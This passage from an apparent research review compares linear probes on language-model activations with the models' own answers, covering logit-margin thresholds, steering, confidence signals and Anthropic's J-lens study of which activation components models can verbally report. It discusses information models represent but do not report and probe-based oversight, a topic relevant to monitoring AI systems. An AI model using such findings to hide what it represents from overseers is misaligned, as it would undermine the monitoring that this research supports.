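| Ingredients its own recipe will omit | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 83.8% | 87.8% | 77.4%, usual outcome per ingredient | Agarwal |

Most of the 26-point gap between the probe and Llama's answers in the first row concerns how well Llama applies the study's labelling conventions, rather than what it represents but doesn't report. A classifier on short character and word sequences scored 86.0% without access to the model, higher than the answers of all four models that Choo and colleagues tested (54.4% to 69.5%). The activations account for the 8 points between 86.0% and 94.0%, and for the probe's larger lead on requests with misleading wording.

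On spoken emphasis, the model's answers scored 62.0%, the same as a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label. When the model's answers differed from the table, they were right 39.5% of the time and the table was right 39.8% of the time. When a recurrent classifier on the same model's activations differed from the table, it was right 51.4% of the time. The prompted models seem to have followed a rule of thumb about where emphasis falls. GPT-4o gave the last word of the sentence the highest level of stress 81.4% of the time, while the readers did so 31.9% of the time.

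The gap is much larger for the audio model. A probe on its language model's activations reached 74.4%, but the instruction-tuned version answered correctly for only 39.2% of words with the recording and 43.1% without it. Part of the gap comes from the model not doing the task at all. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis let it answer freely on 20 sentences, it mostly repeated the numbered words without labelling them.

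The controls change the interpretation of *FactoryBench* even more. Qwen3-4B reported a fault in every recording and was right about 38% of the time. The probe was right 83% of the time, but so was a classifier on simple statistics of the sensor readings, and a probe on a network with random weights reached 84%. Simple features of the data were enough to detect a fault, so the probe needed nothing that the model had learned. For the type of fault, the untrained network again matched the trained one within the margin of error. The model's answers were poor on both tasks, but neither result shows that pretraining gave it knowledge it could not report.

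### Visual detail

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn an image into numbers that a language model can process alongside text. Fu and colleagues attached four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5, and left the encoders unchanged to compare each encoder alone with the whole system. In one task, a photo has one dot and a second photo has four labelled dots, one of which marks the same point in the scene. They tested each encoder alone by comparing its numbers for the first dot with its numbers for each of the four and choosing the closest match. This method needs no training, so it avoids the usual concern that the probe itself learned the task.

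The encoder's readout beat the full model on all six tasks tested. On point matching, the model with the strongest encoder did worse than it did with a blank image. Across tasks, the models' answers followed much the same pattern with and without the picture, which suggests that the language model made little use of it. The visual information still reached most of the language model's layers, because the same readout worked on their activations. Training up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples improved the answers only slightly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the layers connecting the two.

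The readout had an advantage over the model because it received the location of each dot, while the model had to find the dots in the picture. Zhang measured how much this matters by using two kinds of probe on tasks with the same four-option form. One reads the activations at the marked locations. The other reads only those at the position from which the model answers, so it has access to no more than the model's output does. Zhang also refitted the model's answer probabilities on separate data, so that a preference for one letter would not count as missing knowledge.

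On exact copies of irregular shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41% of the time, the probe at the answer position scored 64%, and the readout at the marked locations scored 100%. The 100% is little evidence about the model, because the copies are identical pixel for pixel and the encoder's output is already enough to identify the match. It is fairer to compare the model's answers with the probe at the answer position, and that gap is still 21.3 points after refitting.

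On photographs, almost no gap remains between the model's answer and the probe at the answer position. For two views of the same scene, the probe beat the answer by 2.6 points after refitting. For the same part on two different objects, such as the left legs of two animals, the probe trailed by 2.7 points, which is within the margin of error. On this second task, the readout at the marked locations still beat the probe at the answer position by 16.3 points. The information was in the image activations but did not reach the position where the model answers.

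Newer models also show less of the failure that Fu and colleagues found. On the benchmark they used for matching points in a scene, the four models they tested answered correctly 17.0% to 28.7% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.9% in Zhang's tests.

### When the answer beats the probe

Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, without telling it about the rule. One version imitated recipes in which a program had swapped the five ingredients for substitutes, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. The share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4% to about 90% in both versions.

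Agarwal then trained probes to predict, before the model wrote a recipe, which of the five ingredients it would omit. A linear and a nonlinear probe at each of four layers were trained on 900 dishes and tested on 100 new ones, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. The best probe was 83.8% accurate. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model predicted its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Always predicting the usual outcome for each ingredient was 77.4% accurate, 10.4 points below the model's answers and 6.4 below the best probe.

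The model's answer had some advantages here. Listing ingredients is close to beginning the recipe, and the model could use many tokens to do it, while the probe had a single activation from before the model began writing. The labels also came from the model's own behaviour, so it had no outside convention to learn, unlike in the studies of requests and emphasis.

Neither score cleanly measures knowledge of the rule, because recognising the cuisine is enough to predict some omissions. A Scandinavian salmon dish, for example, has no soy sauce whether or not anyone has banned it. The probe's whole gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes. Agarwal also reports that the model omitted garlic from only 19% of the recipes in the probing data, which cannot be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. Either the probed model had not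 learned the ban well, or the labels came from some other kind of recipe. The answers and the probe can still be compared, because both were tested on the same items, but the comparison may reflect the model's ability to predict its recipes more than its ability to report a learned constraint.

When Agarwal instead asked for the ingredients that a traditional chef would use and the model would avoid, the trained versions named almost none of them. The version trained by imitation named an average of 0.16 of the five, and the version trained by reward named 0.07, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. Mixing 20 examples of correct self-description into the imitation training left the average at 0.16. An investigator who asked only this question would have concluded that the model could not describe its constraints at all.

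Answers also beat probes in some of Zhang's tests. On matching parts of different objects, the refitted answers of InternVL3.5-8B beat the probe at the answer position by 5.9 points, and those of Gemma-3-12B beat it by 5.3. Both differences were outside the margin of error. Apart from a rescaling, a model's output step is a linear readout of its final activation, and it has been trained on far more text than any probe, so a probe fitted to 1,000 examples can miss something that the output step picks up.

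Training a model further to answer questions can also reverse the result. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, so the original model might not have been able to give those answers. But the comparison does show that a probe's lead over the answers of a model without such fine-tuning comes partly from the probe's training.

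### What separates the cases

The size of the gap depends heavily on which positions the probe reads. Zhang describes an earlier test with irregular shapes in which Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29.0% of questions correctly, while a readout at the marked locations reached 74.2%, a gap of 45 points. In Zhang's version, which used a slightly different answer format, the same model scored 31% and a probe at the answer position scored 36%. Nearly all of the original gap came from information that had not reached the answer position.

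The gap may also depend on how clearly the property is defined. Choo and colleagues' prompt included a mechanical rule for deciding whether a request changes something, which was to go by the literal verbs. On that property, Llama's answers were 98.0% accurate and the probe was 99.2% accurate. Deciding whether a request needs outside information takes more judgement, because it depends on what the model can be expected to know already. There, the answers were only 78.8% accurate, compared with 97.3% for the probe. The clear rule may explain the smaller gap on the first property, but that property may also have been easier to recognise.

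The gap between answers and probe in the visual results remained large even when the shapes had names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do best when they can connect what they see to a clear concept in language. To test whether a lack of words explained the gap, Zhang replaced the irregular shapes with outlines of things that have names. Both Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and the probe improved, and the gap narrowed only from 21.3 points to 19.0.

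An answer that a probe can decode does not always help produce the written one. Zhang removed the probe's directions from the activations at the answer position, and in other runs made them two or four times as strong. Accuracy on the irregular shapes changed by at most 0.2 points. The 21-point gap for exact copies therefore concerns information that the output did not depend on, at least at that layer.

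Differences between models remain largely unexplained. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the gap between answers and probes was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama, although the two models are similar in size. When Zhang tested Qwen models on copied shapes, the gap grew from 2 to 4 billion parameters but shrank from 8 to 32 billion. All these comparisons used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

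## Where information is lost between the internal state and the answer

A gap between what a probe detects and what the model answers doesn't show where the information was lost. To find where, Villuri and colleagues measured how well each stage, from the hidden layers to the written answer, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones.

### One verdict, stage by stage

The conclusions came from 30 patterns of logical deduction, each written on 20 topics. Qwen3-0.6B read numbered premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to say in one word whether it followed. Most of the invalid conclusions differed from a valid one only by an added or removed negation. The researchers trained each probe on 29 patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, so that it could not succeed by recognising a pattern from training.

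In the first four layers, probes did little better than guessing (an AUC of at most 0.60). The AUC rose through the middle layers and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave only 0.76. However, a probe still scored 0.82 without the premises, because a sentence with an altered meaning often looks implausible by itself. In the cleanest cases, where the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so in these cases, at least, the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises.

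If the model must choose between YES and NO, only two steps remain after the last layer:

m = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

answer = YES if m > 0, otherwise NO

Here h is the final activation, w_YES and w_NO are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens, and m is the logit margin. The margin is therefore a linear readout like a probe's, with weights taken from the model itself. Each step can only preserve or lose information about whether the conclusion is valid.

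The best probe, at layer 18, had an AUC of 0.964, and the margin had an AUC of 0.887. The answer was always YES, so its AUC was 0.5, the same as guessing. The model lost most of this information at the last step, when it compared the margin with zero.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The bank's six contracts showed the same problem on a small scale. Their margins put most pairs in the right order, but every margin was above zero, ranging from 2.5 to 5.1, so every answer was YES.

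The size of this error is the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. For the six contracts, the mean is 3.65 and the standard deviation is 0.91, so the margins are centred 4.0 standard deviations above the threshold. For Qwen3-0.6B, the error was 4.6 standard deviations. The researchers tried several corrections.

| Method | What it needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Text | 50.0% |
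| One fitted threshold | Logits and labelled examples | 81.0% |
| Threshold at the median margin | Logits, and knowing that half the conclusions are valid | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | Text and four solved problems | 81.4% |
| Written reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens | Text | 90.2% |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | 89.8% |

The fitted threshold was about 2.9, and 81% accuracy is roughly the most any single threshold can achieve with margins this noisy. The threshold has to be estimated from real problems. When the researchers estimated it from prompts with placeholder text, accuracy was only 55.9%. The threshold also depends on the prompt's wording. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question gave 77–83% accuracy on wordings with similar offsets, but 63–75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

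Worked examples had much the same effect as the fitted threshold. On the same conclusions, four examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The order of the conclusions shifted somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples did slightly more than recentre the margins. Much of what looked like hidden knowledge could therefore be reached without access to the model's internals, by someone who had a few solved cases to put in the prompt.

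Written reasoning reached 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margins could reach, so it must have given the model a better basis for its answer. Villuri and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens let the model compute more, but they did not test this. If they are right, an answer given after written reasoning can't be taken as a report of what the model already represented when it read the question.

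The offset also explained why the wording of a prompt mattered so much. The researchers varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across 90 prompts with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, the answers were no better than guessing, even from models whose margins ranked the conclusions well. The version of Qwen3-0.6B that had not been trained to follow instructions already had an offset of 2.6, so that training did not create the problem.

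### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe separates three possible situations.

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A better threshold, fitted or set by worked examples |
| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | Nothing, because there is no verdict to recover |

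"Concealed" means only that the model's output step reads a direction that misses the information, and it does not imply intent. "Absent" here means that a linear probe did not find the information. Like all claims about usable information, this depends on the decoder.

A single model can lose information in more than one way. Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was miscalibration, but the probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, which shows that the model's output direction was also imperfect. The averages for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the output direction and 2.28 along the probe's direction. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they were 3.74 apart along both directions.

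A comparison like this is useful only if it can also show when there is nothing to find. To check this, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a stated position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone gave no clue, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover. On routes of two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe had 0.70. The margin's advantage over guessing was then less than half of the probe's, compared with 83% for the logical conclusions. The amount of information lost before the output can therefore vary a good deal between tasks.

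In one failure that doesn't fit the table, the margins of some larger models reversed when the researchers told them to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 because the model had linked the right verdict to the wrong letter. That is nearly as informative as an AUC of 1, since anyone who knew about the reversal could swap the answers. But no threshold can correct the reversal, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after fitting one.

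### What changes with scale

The probe's lead over the margin almost disappeared in larger models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. It was right in 93.7% of the other 1,087. An overseer who scored the replies by machine would have counted all 113 as errors, although the margins behind them were about as good as those behind the other replies.

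A lead of 0.008 is just large enough to distinguish from zero. A probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, so access to the activations could still correct some mistakes. But these results are limited evidence about large models in general, because both scores were near 1, which left hardly any room for a gap. The gap may be small because larger models lose little information between their activations and their answers on any task, or because this task had become easy for them.

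### Free writing and questions about language

The results so far come from one-word answers. When a model writes freely, the text of its answer can itself reveal whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which were correct. A classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, did better than the probes. With labels based on keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. With more careful labels from two large language models, the classifier scored 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model and the probes 0.818. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. A probe's success in such a test is therefore no evidence that the activations hold more information about correctness than the text does, though they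 may.

A language model may give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still choose the wrong word when asked which should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six older models and found that reading token probabilities nearly always gave results as good as or better than asking the model. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities. They concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

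Asking a model can now give more accurate answers than comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), 17 models judged where the stress belongs in a sentence. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Small models did better when judged by their sentence probabilities than when asked. But when Gemma 4 31B was shown both sentences, it chose the right one 95.3% of the time, far more often than its probabilities favoured it. Pasternak thinks these probabilities are a noisy measure of whether the stress is right because models rarely mark stress unprompted.

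The model still did poorly on yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time. A bias towards YES cannot explain this, because the score depended only on whether the good sentence had a larger margin of YES over NO than the bad one. The model ranked the sentences poorly, and showing it both together improved the ranking.

An accurate answer also may not come from the same information as the model's probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) found that asking models questions and measuring their probabilities both gave high accuracy across 21 open models. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they would predict those of a very similar model. The path from activation to margin to word describes how a model answers a given question, but the answer may not reflect what the model uses when it writes.

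### Evidence for a difference in direction

A misplaced threshold cannot explain every gap. For example, Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% gap between two rankings, and moving a threshold does not change a ranking. Several studies argue that models represent the correct answer along one direction and the answer they are about to give along another.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option (the knowledge probe) and one to predict the option the model would choose. The knowledge probe was rarely much more accurate than the model on tests of school and university knowledge, but it was about 20 points more accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

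The researchers then changed the activations so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀ W_p)⁻¹ (α s_k − s_p)

W_p holds the prediction probe's weights, s_k and s_p are the knowledge and prediction probes' scores for the options, and α sets how strongly the knowledge scores count. This is the smallest change to h that has the desired effect. The table shows the results of making this change at six layers.

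| Questions | Model | Answers before | Answers after | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

These gains show that the prediction direction influences the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model knew the answer, because the method changes that direction to match the knowledge probe's output, and correct output from any other source might work as well. Probes trained on one set of questions mostly failed to help on another, so each may have learned something specific to its own set. When Qwen2.5 7B answered TruthfulQA without multiple-choice options, the method raised its accuracy only from 41.7%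 to 44.2%.

Park and colleagues varied the order of the options and chose the prompts that gave the most balanced answers, so a preference for one option letter does not explain the gap. But a model can also be biased against a kind of answer, wherever it appears. The right choice was "undetermined" in about half of the questions on stereotypes, and Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time. This looks much like a misplaced threshold. Villuri and colleagues point out that earlier work did not compare probes with the model's own margins, or check what could be inferred from the text of the answers alone. Until someone runs these checks on TruthfulQA, we will not know how much of the 20 points requires access to the activations.

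*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) reports a similar study of mathematical problems, some made unsolvable by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. Both probes did better than chance in all seven models, with AUCs of 0.66–0.87 for the first and 0.83–0.94 for the second.

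The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these pairs of probes, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. The directions therefore differ but are clearly related, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

When the prompt said that a problem was very likely unsolvable, the probe for what Gemma 4 31B would say changed its prediction while the solvability probe did not in 55.2% of cases. The reverse happened in 8.4%. The hint seems to have changed mainly what the model was ready to say, much as worked examples moved the margins in the logic task. However, the most explicit hint accompanied only unsolvable problems, and the researchers trained the probes on data from all prompts together, so the solvability probe may have learned partly to detect that hint.

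In Qwen3-4B, steering along both directions made the model correctly call more problems unsolvable. But it also made the model reject up to 80% of the solvable problems, unless the researchers steered only when the solvability probe detected an unsolvable one. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' readings but not the answers. In those two models at least, probes could decode a distinct direction for saying "unsolvable" that did not control what the model said.

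The clearest separation is between a model's representation of how often it answers a question correctly and its representation of the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the directions for the two had a cosine below 0.04, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The information around two such directions can still overlap, so Miao and Ungar also removed ten directions for accuracy at once, and a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. When they read the expected accuracy from a probe and steered the stated confidence to match, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 14.9 points to 3.7.

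A language model's stated confidence may measure something other than the probability that its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models stated their confidence and later decided whether to commit to the answer or withhold it. Their stated confidence followed that decision more closely than it followed whether the answer was correct. If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, "95%" is a fairly accurate report about the model, but people misread it as the chance that the answer is correct.

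### Natural tasks and larger models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. Before the model began to answer, their probes predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven factual tests, a classifier using the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe was useful. Probes on later layers beat the classifier in all eleven, so the activations held information beyond the question's wording.

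On 842 questions, agreement among ten answers to the same question separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did, and about twice as well as stated confidence. The probe was at a disadvantage because it had learned to predict agreement rather than correctness. Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. Ratings from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with ratings in words, and of −0.07 with the model's choice to answer or pass.

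*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports a much larger gap in multi-step arithmetic. When an earlier step was replaced with a wrong one, probes detected the change with an AUC above 0.98, while none of the reported measures of output uncertainty exceeded 0.70. This could be concealment, but those measures capture general uncertainty about the next token. Asking the model "Is the earlier step wrong?" and measuring the margin between YES and NO might have done far better. The probes also barely predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, so detecting the bad step did not reveal what the model would do with it.

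Villuri and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Park and colleagues tested had 32 billion. A fair test of a larger model would need a problem that it can only half solve, as the short routes were for Qwen3-0.6B, because the margin fell furthest behind the probe on those routes.

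## The part of the activations that drives verbal report

A probe starts from a fact, such as whether a contract is forged, and looks for it in the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, starts instead from the tokens the model might say and uses the Jacobian lens to find a direction for each one. It then measures how much of a concept's representation lies along these directions, and tests whether the model can report anything from the rest.

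### From an activation to a list of words

The lens, or J-lens for short, rests on a small experiment. Take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, change it very slightly, and see how the final activations change at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The researchers computed it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged it over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over passages:

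J_ℓ = E over t, t′ ≥ t and passages of [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that layer's matrix and treat the result as a final activation:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The result is a score for every token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens direction for one token.

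Averaging over contexts separates what an activation could make the model say in general from what it does in one passage. Suppose pushing the activation along direction A raises the logit of "fraud" by 3 in one of three passages and by 0 in the other two, while direction B raises it by 1.5 in all three. A is the better direction for "fraud" in the one passage where it has an effect, but its average effect is 1 and B's is 1.5, so the lens ranks B higher. Including later positions also matters, because a model reading a contract is rarely about to write "fraud" as its next word.

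When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and become predictions of the next token in the last few layers, so the researchers worked mainly with layers between 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

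An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the output matrix directly. It agrees with the J-lens in late layers but degrades in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output, and it tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate steps. On a question with "Mars" as the unstated step and "red" as the answer, it listed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers.

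Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the averaged matrix approximates. Let f(h) be the average final activation from position t onward. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, then

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of f(h) from h. A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the Gaussian assumption. Let f(h) = h³. If h is a standard Gaussian, the average slope of f and the slope of the best line are both 3. If h takes only the values 1 and −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best line has slope 1.

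Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the rest of the model is not linear. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B the errors from both sources shrink towards the final layers. This may explain the noise in early layers, where the Anthropic researchers could not tell whether the lens was failing or there was nothing to read. It doesn't explain why the J-lens finds intermediate steps that the tuned lens misses, since the tuned lens is also a linear prediction. The tuned lens may miss them partly because it predicts only the next token.

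Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs contributes most of the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, so they concern words the model is about to write. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or draw on many earlier ones. The lens improved when they kept only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects, but they could not separate the two kinds of contribution, because weakening one weakened the other. A word in the readout may therefore be one the model could report or just one it will write shortly.

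### Splitting a concept in two

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a sum of enough J-lens directions can reproduce any activation. To pick out a meaningful part, the Anthropic researchers allow only a few directions, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights:

h = Σ_{i in S} a_i v_i + r, with a_i ≥ 0 and at most k directions in S

An algorithm called gradient pursuit searches for the directions and weights that leave the smallest remainder r. The weighted sum of those directions is the J-space part of the activation, and the J-space is the set of all such sums. The directions are spread across most of the residual stream, so the J-space is not a block of dimensions reserved for speech.

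To get a vector for a concept such as soccer, the researchers took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. With k set to 16, the J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. Variance here means squared length, so if the whole vector has length 10, the J-space part has length of about 2.5 and the rest about 9.7.

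The central test asks which part determines what the model says. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it in one word. Before it answered, they exchanged its choice for another item:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for the two items, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, c gives the amount of each direction in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", it ends up with 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and the rest of h is unchanged. The model then reports that it was thinking of rugby.

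They repeated the exchange using only the J-space parts of the concept vectors, then using only the remainders, and scaled every change to the same size. In each trial, the new item started outside the model's ten most likely answers. The J-space part moved it into the top five in 59% of trials, the remainder in 5%, and the pure J-lens directions in 88%.

Even that 5% might have been indirect, if later layers detected the concept in the remainder and wrote it back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every layer and position, and the remainder's effect fell to zero.

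This test is partly circular. The researchers chose the J-lens directions for their average effect on output tokens, and they acknowledge that some link to the model's reports follows by construction. The remainder is what is left after removing those directions, so part of its weakness is also built in. The scaling also favours the J-space part, which is only about a quarter as long as the remainder before scaling. The clamping result is harder to explain in these ways, because later layers are nonlinear and could have turned the remainder into an answer by some other route.

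Better evidence comes from questions where the concept is a step towards the answer and the model never says it. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in the question about webs changes the answer from 8 to 6. This swap took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that it doesn't work simply because the "spider" direction contains some of "8". The researchers then built a separate vector for each unstated step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split that vector too. Its J-space part, with k set to 25, held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

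| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder does more in reasoning than in naming, but most of its effect still passes through the J-space.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the question, the model wrote "lightning" where it named the thought and nowhere else. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked nearly as well as the J-lens directions, but the rest of each vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength. The reports also depended on a few attention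 heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. Switching off the 1% of heads that do this most strongly cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, it changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for switching off random heads.

### How much the J-space holds

To estimate how many J-lens directions are active at once, the researchers kept adding directions to the sum until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. Typically, about 25 were active at a given layer and position. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

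Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, however, because related words appear together. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words were in the lens's top 25 at any of the middle layers. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read, so the model was evidently representing the category rather than storing the individual words. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

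### Information that guides the text without being reportable

If verbal report depends on the J-space, a model should be able to use some information that it can't report. The researchers tested this by giving the model different tasks that depend on the same fact.

In the first experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish that never mentioned its language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations across the tokens of the question that followed. The model's answers changed from Spanish to French for the language, from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo for a famous author in that language, and from the peseta to the franc for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages, and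 "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

This shows that continuing the passage didn't depend on the J-space content at the question. The model may still have used J-space content at the passage's tokens, which the exchange didn't change.

The second experiment used text broken into lines of roughly equal length. To continue such text, the model has to track how many characters a line holds. It broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the line length instead, number tokens appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. When they asked for the first letter of that number, number tokens appeared at even more positions, although the answer was only "F".

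The researchers then exchanged every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at all positions. The reported length changed to 65 and the letter to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The unchanged line breaks mean little by themselves, because the lens showed no numbers to exchange in that case. More importantly, the model broke its lines correctly without those numbers. Its count may have been in a form that the lens for number words doesn't detect, and it took a question to convert the count into a form the model could report. The same pattern held across 11 passages.

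The contents of the J-space can also differ from what the model represents elsewhere about the text. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved, although it responded strongly to real Python. Verb tense showed the reverse pattern. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" ranked low in the lens. So the word a model is ready to say may come from an instruction rather than the text, which would mislead anyone who took its answer as a description of the text.

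### What the model can do without it

The researchers also removed J-space content in bulk. At each position, they deleted the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens directions, over a narrower or wider band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, because deleting those would have prevented the model from saying them. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

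| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near the intact model's, even with the widest band | Multiple-choice exam questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Scores well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller intact model | Two-step questions, trivia without answer options, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summaries, translation, sonnets |
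| More robust with written reasoning than without | School mathematics, tested both ways |

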